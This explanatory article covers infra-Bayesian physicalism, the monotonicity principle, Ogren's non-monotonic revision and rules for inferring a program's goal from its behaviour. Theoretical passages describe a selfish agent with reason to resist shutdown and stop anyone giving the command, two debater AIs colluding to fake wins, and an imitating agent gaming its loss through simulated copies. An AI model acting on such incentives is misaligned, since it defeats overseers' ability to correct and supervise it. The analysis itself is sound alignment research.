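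## The monotonicity principle

In Kosoy and Appel's 2021 theory, an agent can want the universe to run a program but can't want it not to. Under this monotonicity principle, the agent's loss for a given computational universe y never rises when α shrinks and more facts about computations become manifest. Kosoy, speaking on AXRP, called the principle "the weirdest and most controversial" thing about the framework. It follows from the bridge transform when the agent judges by the worst case, and she and Appel did not adopt it out of a belief that existence is always good.

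### Why a program might always be running

The bridge transform's test requires that, for every function s, replacing each y in a contribution with s(y) and deleting the weight on triples where s(y) is not in α leaves a member of the hypothesis Θ. Suppose we take a contribution that passes and move some of its weight from a triple (y, α, x) to (y, α′, x), where α′ is a subset of α that still contains y. Shrinking the set can only increase the weight deleted, so what remains is nowhere larger than before. Θ contains everything below its members, so the altered contribution also passes.

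Kosoy and Appel state this as Proposition 2.4. Weight in the transformed belief can always move to a smaller α. In the extreme case, α = {y} and the universe runs every program on the list. A belief that allows a program to be unrealized therefore also allows it to be realized, so the agent can never be certain that a program isn't running, although it can be certain that one is.

The unreliable lamp from earlier sections left a program unrealized with probability at most 0.3. The table gives the worst expected loss for two agents. One has a loss of 1 if the program is unrealized and 0 if it is realized, and the other has the reverse.

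| How the lamp responds to the output | Agent that wants the program to run | Agent that wants it not to run |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 0 | 1 |
| Unreliably | 0.3 | 1 |
| Not at all | 1 | 1 |

The agent that wants the program not to run has a loss of 1 even if nothing in its hypothesis depends on the program. It has no reason to switch off the computer, because its loss would still be 1 afterwards. Kosoy defended this on AXRP by arguing that a finer description of the world might always reveal further programs, perhaps even suffering people encoded in something smaller than quantum fields.

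### The loss that the agent acts on

A designer can still write down a loss function that violates the principle. The theory will accept it, but the agent will behave as if the designer had written a different one. For any function f on pairs, let

fmax(y, α) = max f(y, α′),

where the maximum runs over all sets α′ ⊆ α that contain y. In other words, fmax is the largest value of f among outcomes with the same y and at least as many manifest facts. According to Proposition 3.1, if weight in a belief can always move to a smaller α, the worst expected value of f equals the worst expected value of fmax.

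Since fmax is never smaller than f, its worst expected value can't be smaller either. To prove the other direction, we take the contribution that is worst for fmax and move the weight on each pair to the α′ at which f is largest. The belief also contains this new contribution, and the expected value of f under it equals the expected value of fmax under the old one.

fmax itself always obeys the monotonicity principle, because a smaller α leaves fewer sets to maximize over. Kosoy and Appel conclude that one might as well require the loss function to obey the principle from the start.

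The agent discards the pairs that don't fit a policy before it looks for the worst case, which slightly complicates the argument. Under the naive counterfactual, whether a pair fits depends only on y, so moving weight to a smaller α doesn't affect the fit. Under the fair counterfactual, a smaller α can make the agent responsible for more histories, and a pair stops fitting if the agent's program departs from the policy on one of them. But if the program follows the policy on every history in y, the pair fits whatever α is, and the argument still holds.

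### Red rooms and green rooms

To explain the principle to a reader of the original post, Kosoy described an agent that cares only about the experiences of being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent has no memory, so it can't experience going from one room to the other. Leaving entanglement aside, the universe can run the agent's program on the red room, on the green room, on both or on neither. The principle requires that running it on neither is at least as bad as running it on either one alone, which in turn is at least as bad as running it on both. It doesn't rank the red room alone against the green room alone.

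Suppose the red room is horrible and the green room is pleasant, and the designer intends the losses in the second column.

| What the universe runs | Intended loss, f | Outcomes with at least as many manifest facts | fmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | All four | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.9 | Red only, both | 0.9 |
| Green only | 0.1 | Green only, both | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | Both | 0.5 |

The designer wanted the agent to prefer not existing (a loss of 0.5) to being in the red room (a loss of 0.9). Under fmax both outcomes have a loss of 0.9, so this preference disappears. The agent also becomes indifferent between the green room alone and both rooms together. Its only remaining preference is for outcomes that include the green room over outcomes that don't.

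This can reverse a decision. Suppose a caretaker with the same loss function must decide whether to switch the agent on, and expects it to wake in the red room with probability 0.9 and in the green room with probability 0.1. With the intended losses, switching it on has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for leaving it off. With fmax, switching it on has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, compared with 0.9 for leaving it off. A caretaker using fmax therefore switches the agent on, and would do so even if the chance of the green room were one in a million.

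The reader asked whether the principle sets a baseline to which the agent's actual values are added. Kosoy replied that it is only an inequality, and the agent may have any loss that satisfies it. For example, the losses could be 1 for neither room, 0.9 for red, 0.1 for green and 0.1 for both. This agent values the red room only slightly, but still prefers it to nothing.

### No world is bad on balance

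If running more programs never raises the loss, no world can be net negative. The destruction of everything is the worst future that could follow a given past, or tied for the worst. Creating a second world with no causal connection to this one does no harm, whatever happens in it. For a selfish agent, death is the worst outcome and an extra copy of itself never makes things worse. These claims hold for a fixed y, so the agent can still prefer that a program had a different output, but it can't prefer that the program not run given the output it has.

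Under the monotonicity principle, an agent can be indifferent to whether a program runs, but it can't prefer that the program not run. On AXRP, Filan imagined one program that is a happy person living a fun life and another that is a person who wishes they did not exist. He took the principle to mean that an agent must want both to run or want both not to run, but the principle rules out the second option.

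An agent with a permitted loss can still prefer one life to another. It can assign a lower loss to a world that runs a patient in comfort than to one that runs the same patient in agony, and so have a reason to give the patient morphine. But the monotonicity principle requires a world that runs both programs to be at least as good as one that runs only the comfortable patient. The principle therefore implies, contrary to a doctor's judgment, that leaving the patient in agony and simulating a comfortable one elsewhere is at least as good as treating the patient.

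The principle also makes a selfish agent hard to switch off. Its loss after shutdown equals the loss from the worst way its life could have continued, so it has a reason to resist. A designer could try assigning the worst possible loss to every life that continues after a shutdown command. The agent would then be indifferent about obeying, but it would get the worst loss either way, so it would have a reason to stop anyone from giving the command. An agent that is not selfish may not care about its own shutdown, and its worst outcome is the destruction of whatever it does care about.

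Two physicalist agents can't have completely opposed goals either. If L and −L both obey the principle, neither can depend on which facts are manifest. This is a problem for "debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems by having two of them argue against each other, with one's gain being the other's loss. Two selfish physicalist debaters would both do well if the universe ran each of them with the input "I won the debate", so they would have a reason to cooperate to make this happen.

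### Four responses

Kosoy and Appel admitted that people seem to have preferences that contradict the principle, since they can imagine worlds they would call net negative. Most of us would consider a world containing only people in agony worse than an empty one. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a critical post from 2023, describes the physicalist agent as acting as if no event had negative value, and contrasts this with the intuition that creating suffering people is actively bad. Kosoy and Appel were not sure what to think, and listed four possible responses in rough order of plausibility.

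The first explanation offered is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors had no need to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating the human mind as metaphysically privileged. The theory might then need an account of Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe. Such an agent could add a "theory of epiphenomena" to each hypothesis to predict things such as which of several copies "I" will experience being. If the agent expected to be the copy in the red room, the existence of a copy in the green room would not comfort it.

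This may be part of the explanation, but the added theory looks a lot like a bridge rule, because it again singles out one place in the universe as the agent's own. The response also doesn't account for people who think that minds are computations and that simulating someone in agony is therefore wrong, a view that is hardly a remnant of dualism. Even if the diagnosis is right, it doesn't help an AI built on the theory to represent what its imperfectly physicalist users want.

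Another possibility is that something is wrong with the formalism. Kosoy and Appel considered an easy way to avoid the principle, by building the belief only from contributions with as few manifest facts as the hypothesis allows. The agent could then be certain that a program is not running. They rejected this change because it breaks the result that a more detailed or more definite hypothesis never gives a less informative belief, and they expected losing that result to interfere with learning. For example, an agent given a description of a room that omits a chip in the wall might be certain that nothing there runs a particular program, then become certain that something does when the description includes the chip. With the original bridge transform, the added detail would only narrow down what the agent already considered possible.

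Later work supports the response, since *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adopted a version of the repair and accepted the loss of one refinement property.

 

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the principle follows from infra-Bayesianism itself, even without physicalism, under certain reasonable extra assumptions. This might happen if a bad event could always be taking place out of the agent's sight. The worst case would then include the event whatever the agent did, so the agent would have no reason to prevent it. But worst-case reasoning alone does not lead to this result. For example, an infra-Bayesian agent with sensors can have a loss function that is high when a warning light comes on, and it will act to keep the light off if it is certain that the action works.

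Third, Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent can never be certain what death is like. The agent has never died before, so unless its prior is dogmatic, it gives some probability to outcomes in which it doesn't really die. These potential "afterlives" make death better than the worst case. Someone who seems to prefer death to a miserable life could then have a permitted loss function and a prior biased towards not believing in death. Similar reasoning applies to the destruction of everything an unselfish agent cares about.

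The difficulty is that the agent may need to give an afterlife a high probability. Suppose the worst continuation of a selfish agent's life has a loss of 0.9, a good afterlife has a loss of 0.1, and the agent gives the afterlife probability p. The expected loss of dying is 0.9(1 − p) + 0.1p = 0.9 − 0.8p. If p is 0.01, this is 0.892, so the agent prefers death only to lives that are almost as bad as possible. To prefer death to a life with a loss of 0.6, it would need p to be above 0.375. Many people who would make such a choice say they expect nothing after death, and it seems wrong to attribute a strong belief in an afterlife to them just to make their choice fit the theory.

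The last option is to accept the principle and its odd consequences as correct. In support of this, one reader of the post suggested, without claiming much confidence, that evolution gave people an overwhelming drive to avoid certain kinds of suffering, and that preferring not to exist is an unintended side effect that might not survive enough reflection. But evolution also gave people their love for their children, and few would give that up on learning where it came from. Accepting the principle would also mean accepting both that death is always bad and that somebody who fills an empty universe with people in agony has done nothing wrong.

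Kosoy reviewed the article about a year after it appeared and called the apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the formalism. Her thinking had changed a little, but every solution she knew of still required accepting something philosophically strange. Even so, the theory remained her best guess about naturalized induction.

### How much harm the principle would do

Kosoy and Appel expected the principle to do little harm in their toy model, in which an AI pursues a user's goal about a cellular automaton. However, they described two kinds of scenario in which the AI might choose wrongly.

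In one case, the AI has to choose between the destruction of everything and a future that is even worse. It can't prefer destruction, so it may choose the terrible future. Kosoy and Appel reply that if these are the only options, something has probably gone terribly wrong already. However, the same error can affect ordinary choices about risk. Suppose the user assigns a loss of 0.5 to destruction, 0.9 to a terrible future and 0.1 to a good one. The AI assigns the same losses to the two futures, but its loss for destruction has to be at least as high as its loss for the terrible future, so it assigns 0.9 to destruction too.

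| Plan | Chance of destruction | Chance of a terrible future | Chance of a good future | User's expected loss | AI's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 0 | 95% | 0.120 | 0.140 |
| B | 0 | 4% | 96% | 0.132 | 0.132 |

The user would choose plan A, but the AI chooses plan B. Nothing has gone wrong yet, and a good future is very likely under either plan. The AI puts too much effort into avoiding destruction relative to avoiding outcomes the user considers worse.

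In the other kind of scenario, the AI creates several disconnected worlds, at least one good and some bad. If the loss depends on the best world, the bad ones don't count. Kosoy and Appel thought an AI would usually have no incentive to create bad worlds, but noted an exception when it must find a compromise between several users. Suppose a shared world would give Alice and Bob a loss of 0.3 each. The AI could instead create one world for Alice and another for Bob, and calculate a loss of 0.1 for each user. But if Alice's world contains things that Bob considers atrocities, his real loss might be 0.8. The average would then be 0.45, which is worse than the compromise.

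A more common incentive may arise when an AI looks for a good plan for a society. It might simulate thousands of candidate plans and carry out the best one. If the simulations are detailed enough to contain people, every rejected plan is a disconnected world in which those people may have suffered. Under the monotonicity principle, these worlds can't raise the AI's loss, so it has no reason to compare the plans by a cruder method.

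Kosoy and Appel suggested that the problems might be milder in approaches where the AI doesn't have to learn the user's loss function, such as imitating people. A person who refuses to create miserable worlds would be a good model. But this depends on the AI imitating the person. If the AI is a selfish physicalist agent whose goal is to imitate accurately, it can get a low loss by running its own code on inputs that show it imitating perfectly. If that loss depends on its best-off copy, its failures in the real world would not increase it.

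## Loss functions without the monotonicity principle

In April 2025, Marcus Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which removes the monotonicity principle from the theory. He credits the mathematics to Kosoy. In this version, an agent can be certain that a program is not running, so it can want the program not to run and act accordingly. The method resembles the repair that Kosoy and Appel considered in 2021 and rejected because they expected it to interfere with learning.

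### Computationalist hypotheses

In the original theory, a hypothesis Θ is a joint belief about computations and physical states, and the agent gets its beliefs about pairs (y, α) by transforming Θ. The revision defines hypotheses directly on pairs. A computationalist hypothesis Ψ is an ultracontribution on Γ × 2^Γ that meets two conditions:

1. Ψ gives weight only to pairs in elΓ, so y is always a member of α.
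2. Take any contribution in Ψ and any function s from Γ to Γ. Replace every y with s(y), leave α as it was, and delete the weight on any pair where s(y) is not in α. What remains must also be in Ψ.

As an example of the second condition, suppose Γ = {1, 2, 3} and Ψ contains the contribution with all its weight on (1, {1, 2, 3}). Then Ψ must also contain the contributions with all their weight on (2, {1, 2, 3}) and (3, {1, 2, 3}). If the physical world is consistent with all three universes, the agent can't rule any of them out. But Ψ can contain the contribution with all its weight on (1, {1}) without containing any of the others, because 1 is the only member of {1}.

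An agent therefore can't be sure of a program's output unless the program is realized. Suppose that under Ψ, 7 × 9 is certainly 63, but Ψ also gives weight to an α containing a universe where the product is 42. Changing y to that universe would produce a contribution that Ψ excludes. The product must therefore be 63 in every member of α, which by definition means the multiplication is realized.

The same reasoning applies when one program controls another. Suppose that, according to Ψ, a machine runs program Q if program P outputs 0, nothing else runs Q, and P outputs a single bit. If α didn't determine P's output, the output could change without changing α, and so without changing whether Q runs. This would contradict Ψ, so P must be realized as well. If P had more than two possible outputs, it might be only partly realized, because the physical world only has to determine whether the output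 is 0. Logically equivalent programs are also realized together. For example, if Ψ excludes every universe in which an agent's source code and its compiled version differ, then one is realized exactly when the other is.

The beliefs produced by the original bridge transform meet both conditions. They also always allow weight to move to a smaller α, which is where the monotonicity principle comes from. The revision no longer requires this property.

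Mixtures, intersections and convex hulls of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist hypotheses. The theory needs this to hold for mixtures because the agent mixes its hypotheses by their prior weights. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* presents these results as weak evidence that the concept is natural. The evidence does seem weak, since the operation in the second condition is linear, and mixing tends to preserve conditions of that kind.

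The definition does not mention the physical state space Φ, which Kosoy had thought the theory might not need. She has since renamed the framework "formal computational realism", partly because she thinks a physical theory is meaningless until one combines it with beliefs about computable mathematics. Physics is still the natural starting point for building a hypothesis, but building one from physics requires a new bridge transform.

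### The conservative bridge transform

The new transform compares contributions by how few facts they make manifest. One contribution ranks above another if we can reach it by moving weight from triples (y, α, x) to triples (y, α′, x), where α′ contains all of α, and possibly adding more weight. Starting from a joint belief Θ about computations and physics, the conservative bridge transform, CBr(Θ), takes five steps:

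1. Apply the original transform, which the revision calls "liberal", to get Br(Θ).
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, meaning those with no other contribution in Br(Θ) ranked above them.
3. For each of these contributions and every function s, replace y with s(y), delete the weight on triples where s(y) is not in α, and include the result.
4. Take the closed convex hull, which adds every mixture and every limit.
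5. Take the downward closure, which adds every contribution that gives no triple a larger weight.

Step 2 removes the monotonicity principle. Step 3 ensures that the second condition on hypotheses holds, and the last two steps turn the result into an ultracontribution. The downward closure in step 5 reduces weights but doesn't move them to a smaller α, so it doesn't restore the principle.

For example, suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is off whatever the output is. The liberal transform includes a contribution with all its weight on output 0 and α = {0}, so it allows that the program may be running. It also includes one with all its weight on output 0 and α = {0, 1}. The second ranks above the first, so step 2 removes the first. All the surviving contributions have α = {0, 1}, and the later steps don't change this, so the agent is certain that the program isn't running.

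Kosoy interprets the new transform as assuming that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. Similarly, people assume that no train leaves at 3 a.m. if the timetable doesn't list one.

If the lamp shows the output perfectly, each of its states rules out one of the two outputs, so the program is certainly realized under both transforms. An unreliable lamp gives a result between these cases.

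Now suppose the agent wants the program not to run, so its loss is 1 if the program is realized and 0 otherwise. A computer will run the program and display its output unless the agent unplugs it. Under the liberal transform, the worst expected loss is 1 either way, so the agent has no reason to act. Under the conservative transform, the loss is 0 if the agent unplugs the computer and 1 if it doesn't.

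Ogren proves that dropping the physical state from CBr(Θ) always leaves a computationalist hypothesis (Proposition 2). If we apply the transform to a computationalist hypothesis, treating its manifest facts as if they were the physical state, we get back the same hypothesis (Proposition 3). It follows that every computationalist hypothesis, including any that denies that certain programs are running, is the conservative transform of some joint belief about computations and physics (Corollary 1).

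An agent that suspects hidden programs everywhere can therefore still have a hypothesis that allows for them, but the theory no longer forces every agent to have one, as it did in 2021.

### The loss of refinement

According to Proposition 2.9 of the 2021 article, if Θ₁ is a subset of Θ₂, then the liberal transform Br(Θ₁) is a subset of Br(Θ₂). A sharper belief about computations and physics therefore gives a sharper belief about which programs are running. Sharpening a hypothesis, like adding physical detail, never raises its expected loss.

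The conservative transform lacks this property, as *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows with a small counterexample. It has one physical state and two computational universes, 1 and 2, which we can think of as the two possible outputs of a single program. The first belief is total ignorance, which allows every contribution. The second is certainty that universe 1 is correct. Let the loss be 1 if the program is realized and 0 if it is not.

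| Belief | Pairs allowed, liberal | Worst loss, liberal | Pairs allowed, conservative | Worst loss, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ignorance | All four pairs in elΓ | 1 | (1, {1, 2}) and (2, {1, 2}) | 0 |
| Universe 1 is correct | (1, {1}) | 1 | (1, {1}) | 1 |

The second belief refines the first, but the conservative loss rises from 0 to 1. Under the liberal transform, total ignorance means any combination of computations and physics is possible. The conservative transform converts the same ignorance into confidence that computations and physics are unrelated. The second belief is then subject to the rule that certainty about an output requires the program to be realized. The physical state is the same in both rows, so the extra loss comes entirely from the agent's mathematical knowledge.

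This would be reasonable if the agent had learned the output by running the program, but the counterexample has only one physical state, so it contains no memory of a run. For an agent that dislikes the program, knowing its output in advance is as bad as having it run.

Kosoy and Appel also expected their version of the repair to break Proposition 2.10, which covers more detailed physical descriptions. A small change to the example confirms this for the conservative transform. Suppose the single physical state turns out to be two states, a chip storing 1 and a chip storing 2, and the chip always stores the program's output. If we ignore the chip, the belief is total ignorance again, so the loss is 0. If we include it, the program is certainly realized and the loss is 1. The added detail contradicts what the agent was confident of, rather than narrowing down what it thought possible.

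However, these failures affect only agents whose losses violate the monotonicity principle. If a non-negative loss obeys the principle, its worst case can always be found among the contributions with the fewest manifest facts. The conservative transform keeps these contributions and adds nothing that the liberal transform lacks, so the two transforms give the same loss for every policy. An agent that wants gliders, or a selfish agent with the loss Lphys, behaves as it did in the 2021 theory, and sharpening its hypotheses still never raises its loss.

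### Newly permitted loss functions

A designer can now give an agent a loss that treats some worlds as worse than an empty one. In the earlier example of the red and green rooms, the designer's intended losses were 0.82 for switching the agent on and 0.5 for leaving it off, but under the 2021 theory the caretaker still switched it on. If the physical world perfectly records what happens in each room, the conservative transform gives these same losses, and the caretaker leaves the agent off.

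Without the monotonicity principle, a loss can penalize the simulation of a person in agony, or rank a world of suffering people as worse than no world at all. Two agents can also have completely opposed losses, L and 1 − L, which removes one obstacle to using physicalist agents in a debate. The agents still may not behave as opponents, because each judges its plans by its own worst case, and both could prefer a plan that makes the outcome less uncertain.

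Without the monotonicity principle, a selfish agent's life that ends early need not get the loss of its worst continuation. The designer can instead choose a loss for being switched off, say 0.5. The agent would then accept shutdown if it expected a loss above 0.5 from continuing, and resist if it expected less. Choosing a suitable number may be hard if the agent's prospects vary a lot.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also points out that a selfish agent with several copies need not care only about its best-off copy. In the earlier two-step example, a copy that saw 1 had a loss of 0.2 and a copy that saw 0 had a loss of 0.8. Here are three ways to combine these losses, with a loss of 0.5 for having no copies where the rule allows it.

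| What the universe runs | Best-off copy | Average | Worst-off copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, which sees 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| One copy, which sees 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two copies, which see 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| No copy | At least 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the best-off rule obeys the monotonicity principle. The other two give an agent a reason to help a copy that has seen 0 even when another copy has seen 1. But under the average, the agent can also reduce its loss by preventing its worse-off copies from ever running. Under the worst-off rule, anybody with a computer can threaten to simulate the agent seeing 0. The best-off rule makes the agent immune to such threats.

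In 2021, the loss could already be a sum over copies, provided that no copy raised it. Without that restriction, a copy with a bad life can raise the loss. The problem of near-copies then applies to bad experiences as well as good ones.

The revision leaves one limit on the agent's goals. The agent can be confident that a program isn't running, but not about what the program would have output. Suppose an agent wants a program to output 1, whether or not anything runs it. If the program is unrealized and both outputs are in α, the second condition doesn't let the agent rely on the output being 1. It has to plan for the possibility that the output is 0, much as it did under the liberal transform.

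### Whether the revision interferes with learning

Kosoy and Appel's 2021 objection was an unproven prediction. The revision confirms that refinement fails but doesn't settle how this affects learning. Settling that would require a definition of regret for physicalist agents (how much worse an agent does than it could have done had it known the truth from the start) and a proof that some agent's regret stays small. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists both as future work.

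Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle reflected a fact about learning that is still true in the new framework. An agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't. This limits what anyone could hope to prove about regret.

For example, suppose an agent has a loss of 1 if program Q runs. It gives weight 0.99 to the hypothesis that nothing runs Q, and 0.01 to the hypothesis that a chip sealed in the wall is about to run it. Heating the wall would disable any chip before it started, but would add 0.05 to the loss. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.01, so the agent does nothing. If the chip exists, the agent's loss is 1, when it could have been 0.05. The regret is 0.95, and experience would not reduce it, because nothing the agent can observe depends on whether the chip exists.

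An agent that wants Q to run doesn't have this problem, because it can remove the doubt by running Q on its own computer. Under the liberal transform, the agent that dislikes Q has no regret about the chip either, but only because it expects the worst whatever it does. It wouldn't heat the wall even if the second hypothesis had weight 0.99. Under the conservative transform, it heats the wall once that weight exceeds 0.05, as a sensible agent with this goal would.

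Kosoy later restricted the definition of learning to computable mathematics, which partly avoids the difficulty. The agent first experiments on a trusted computer, then produces a program to deal with the outside world. Its prior about the physical universe stays fixed, and its loss doesn't have to obey the monotonicity principle. The agent isn't supposed to learn whether there is a chip in the wall, so failing to learn this doesn't count as regret. Its response to the chip depends on its prior, as in the example.

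This definition also ignores the side effects of the experiments, including any harm to simulated people, because an agent that took them into account could not experiment freely. An agent whose loss penalizes simulated suffering might therefore still cause some while it learns. Kosoy has stated the definition but has not proved that any agent satisfies it.

Another open problem is whether the conservative transform is the right one. Ogren proposes looking for a list of desirable properties that only one bridge transform has. The conservative transform doesn't satisfy refinement, so the list would have to omit refinement for the conservative transform to qualify. Including the ability to deny that a program is running would exclude the liberal transform.

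## Working out another program's goal from its behaviour

In every example so far, a designer chose the agent's loss function by hand. This doesn't work for an agent meant to serve somebody else, because people can rarely state what they want as a function on pairs (y, α). But people do act on what they want, and Kosoy and Appel's formula for the loss of a policy, Lpol, can also be used in reverse, to look for a loss function that a given program is good at minimizing. The difficulty is that every program is good at minimizing some loss function, such as one that assigns the lowest loss to exactly what the program does.

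### Physicalist intelligence

A program with source code G follows one particular policy, written G*. To measure how well the program pursues a goal, Kosoy and Appel compare G* with random policies. Their Definition 1.6 calls the result physicalist intelligence:

g = −log₂ Pr[Lpol(π) ≤ Lpol(G*)],

where π is a random policy from a fixed distribution ξ. With logarithms to base 2, g is in bits. If one policy in 1,024 does at least as well as G*, then g is 10, and each further bit halves the share.

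A share of policies means the same thing for every goal, so it is a better measure than the loss itself. A loss of 0.3 might be very good for one goal and very bad for another.

Both sides of the comparison use the same source code, prior and loss function. The comparison therefore evaluates a random policy π as if G, at its own position in the universe, had output what π prescribes. If the universe never runs G, the choice of policy normally doesn't affect the loss, so all policies tie and g is 0.

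### Trading success against simplicity

A high g is not enough to show that a program has a goal. Tamsin Leake's post *PreDCA*, a summary of Kosoy's proposal for an AI that serves its user, gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being the exact table it is. The remedy is to penalize complicated goals. For a utility function U, which is a loss function with the sign reversed, the rule is

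Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[π does at least as well as G* by U].

K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The denominator equals 2^(−g), so the weight of U is 2^(g − K(U)). A goal gains a point for each bit of g and loses a point for each bit of its own description. The best score that any goal achieves also measures how far the program is an agent at all. (The prose in *PreDCA* describes the denominator as the chance that a random policy does worse, but the formula counts policies that do at least as well, in line with Definition 1.6.)

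For example, suppose a program gets out of a maze on its first attempt. The maze has 20 forks, the program can turn left or right at each, and only one sequence of turns leads out. If ξ amounts to tossing a coin at every fork, one policy in 2^20 (about one in a million) does as well. The description lengths in the table are made up.

| Possible goal | K(U) | Policies that do at least as well | g | g − K(U) |
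|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get out of the maze | 10 | 1 in 2^20 | 20 | 10 |
| Take exactly these 20 turns | 20 | 1 in 2^20 | 20 | 0 |
| Reach the tenth fork's exit | 12 | 1 in 2^10 | 10 | −2 |
| Keep walking | 4 | All | 0 | −4 |

The first two goals pick out the same behavior, so they have the same g. They differ only in length, which makes the first 2^10 = 1,024 times as probable as the second. Among these four candidates, "get out of the maze" has 99.9 per cent of the probability.

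The second row generalizes the example of a table whose goal is to be a table. For any program, one can write a goal that rewards doing exactly what the program does. Such a goal needs little more than a copy of the program, and one of Kosoy's readers suggested that this small overhead made it a serious rival to any other explanation. Kosoy replied that from her point of view the overhead was very large. A good explanation has to be much shorter than the behavior it explains, and a goal that contains the whole program is no shorter than the program itself.

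### The copy-the-brain objection

A reader of *PreDCA* asked which distribution the random policies are drawn from. If every sequence of actions is equally likely, and a person takes more actions than the number of bits needed to specify their brain, the rule seems to imply that the person's only goal is to act exactly as a copy of their brain would.

The objection is correct for that distribution. Suppose a 1,000-bit program chooses between two actions at each step. It has a 10-bit goal for which one of the two actions is always right, and it chooses the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. A random sequence does at least as well if at most 10 per cent of its actions are wrong.

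| Steps | Score of the 10-bit goal | Score of "do exactly what this program does" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 525 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1,057 | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 2,651 | 4,000 |

The copying goal gains one bit of g at every step, since only one sequence satisfies it. The real goal gains about half a bit per step, because the program makes mistakes and many other sequences would satisfy the goal at least as well. After roughly 2,100 steps the copying goal scores higher, and further observation only strengthens the wrong conclusion that copying is the program's goal. This problem would not arise for a program that never made mistakes, but people make many.

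Kosoy and Appel suggest using a simplicity prior for ξ instead. A policy that takes K bits to describe then has a weight of about 2^(−K) or more. G* is one of the policies that do at least as well as G*, so the probability in the definition of g is at least G*'s own weight. For the 1,000-bit program, g is therefore at most about 1,000, whatever the goal and however many steps the program takes. The copying goal takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so its score is at most about 0.

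In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research program, Kosoy gives a similar bound for a related measure of agency. A computable policy's score is at most about the length of its description in bits. She interprets the score as the number of those bits that contribute to the policy's agency. For example, a long list of random turns in a maze takes many bits to describe, but probably none of them help achieve any goal that has a short description.

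### Counting the cost of computation

The simplicity prior resolves the objection about copying, but it also lowers the scores of real goals. The prior includes a program that lists every policy, calculates how well each does by U, and follows the best. This program consists of a description of U and a fixed search procedure. If the procedure takes 300 bits, the program's weight is about 2^(−(K(U) + 300)). The program does at least as well as G* because it follows the best policy. So g is at most K(U) + 300, and no program can score above 300 for any goal.

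The bound fails if the prior over hypotheses is uncomputable, as AIXI's is, because no search program can then calculate the expected utilities exactly. Kosoy at first thought description length alone could not work, but changed her mind for this reason. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* then argued that a very powerful optimizer might still get a low score, because a short program can approximate AIXI extremely well if it runs for an extremely long time. Kosoy agreed, and said this was why she expected the version without limits on computation to be only a toy model.

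Her more realistic version counts running time and memory as well as length. It uses the logarithm of the running time, so searching through 2^20 possibilities counts about as much as storing 20 bits. In the maze, a program that tries every route internally then counts as no simpler than one that stores the right turns. The score is still 10, because it is easier to say what counts as getting out than to find the way. The copying goal still gains nothing, since checking whether someone has acted like the program requires running the program.

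Kosoy defined this version for Cartesian agents. In the physicalist setting, someone would also have to decide how to account for the computer on which the agent runs its experiments, because an agent with a faster computer can do better without being any cleverer.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann demonstrated another limitation of simplicity for agents that are not fully rational. They divide behavior into a goal and a planner, the procedure that turns the goal into actions. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and many different pairs produce the same one. They showed that some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy itself. The sensible pair is more complex, because it contains enough information to reconstruct the policy and also to identify which actions were mistakes, so choosing the simplest pair would not select it.

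Suppose a woman plays chess fairly well, and her policy takes 1,000 bits to describe. The last column gives each goal's score under Kosoy's rule, assuming "win at chess" takes 50 bits to describe and has a g of 200.

| Goal | Planner | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|
| Play exactly as she does | Always does what is best for the goal | About 0 |
| Avoid playing as she does | Always does what is worst for the goal | About −1,000 |
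| None, since all outcomes are equal | Plays as she does whatever the goal is | About 0 |
| Win at chess | Tries to win but makes certain mistakes | 150 |

An observer who looks for the shortest complete explanation would choose among the first three rows. The goals in the first two rows are exact opposites, so without further assumptions, an AI that intends to help her but acts on the wrong one could cause nearly the worst possible outcome for her real goal.

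Kosoy's rule selects the last row because it assumes, in addition to simplicity, that a program tries to do well by its goal. Doing badly never counts in a goal's favor, which rules out the second row. The goal also doesn't have to explain all of the behaviour. "Win at chess" only has to be a goal that few policies achieve as well as she does, so it doesn't have to account for her mistakes.

Reading the rule as an application of Bayes's theorem shows a drawback of the second assumption. Dividing by the share of policies that do at least as well amounts to assuming that a program with goal U picks at random among the policies that reach a certain standard, so its mistakes should have no pattern. Suppose a maze has 100 forks, with a coin down one of the two passages at each, and a program collects 90 of the coins. The goal "collect coins" takes 10 bits to describe, and ξ again chooses between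 the passages with equal probability at each fork.

| The 10 coins the program misses | Score of "collect coins" | Score of "collect all the coins but these" |
|---|---|---|
| Have nothing in common | 46 | 46 |
| Are the ones behind blue doors | 46 | 85 |

In both rows, the second goal has a g of 100, since only one route satisfies it perfectly. If the missed coins have nothing in common, listing them takes 44 bits, which cancels the gain. But if they are all behind blue doors, describing them might take only 5 bits. Under the rule, the program's goal is then to avoid blue doors, even though the program may have mistaken the doors for walls.

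Many human errors are systematic in this way. A man who keeps putting off a medical appointment may dread the clinic, underestimate the risk or truly prefer not to know. If he does it consistently enough, the rule will count avoiding the clinic among his goals. This is a milder form of the mistake that Armstrong and Mindermann warned about.

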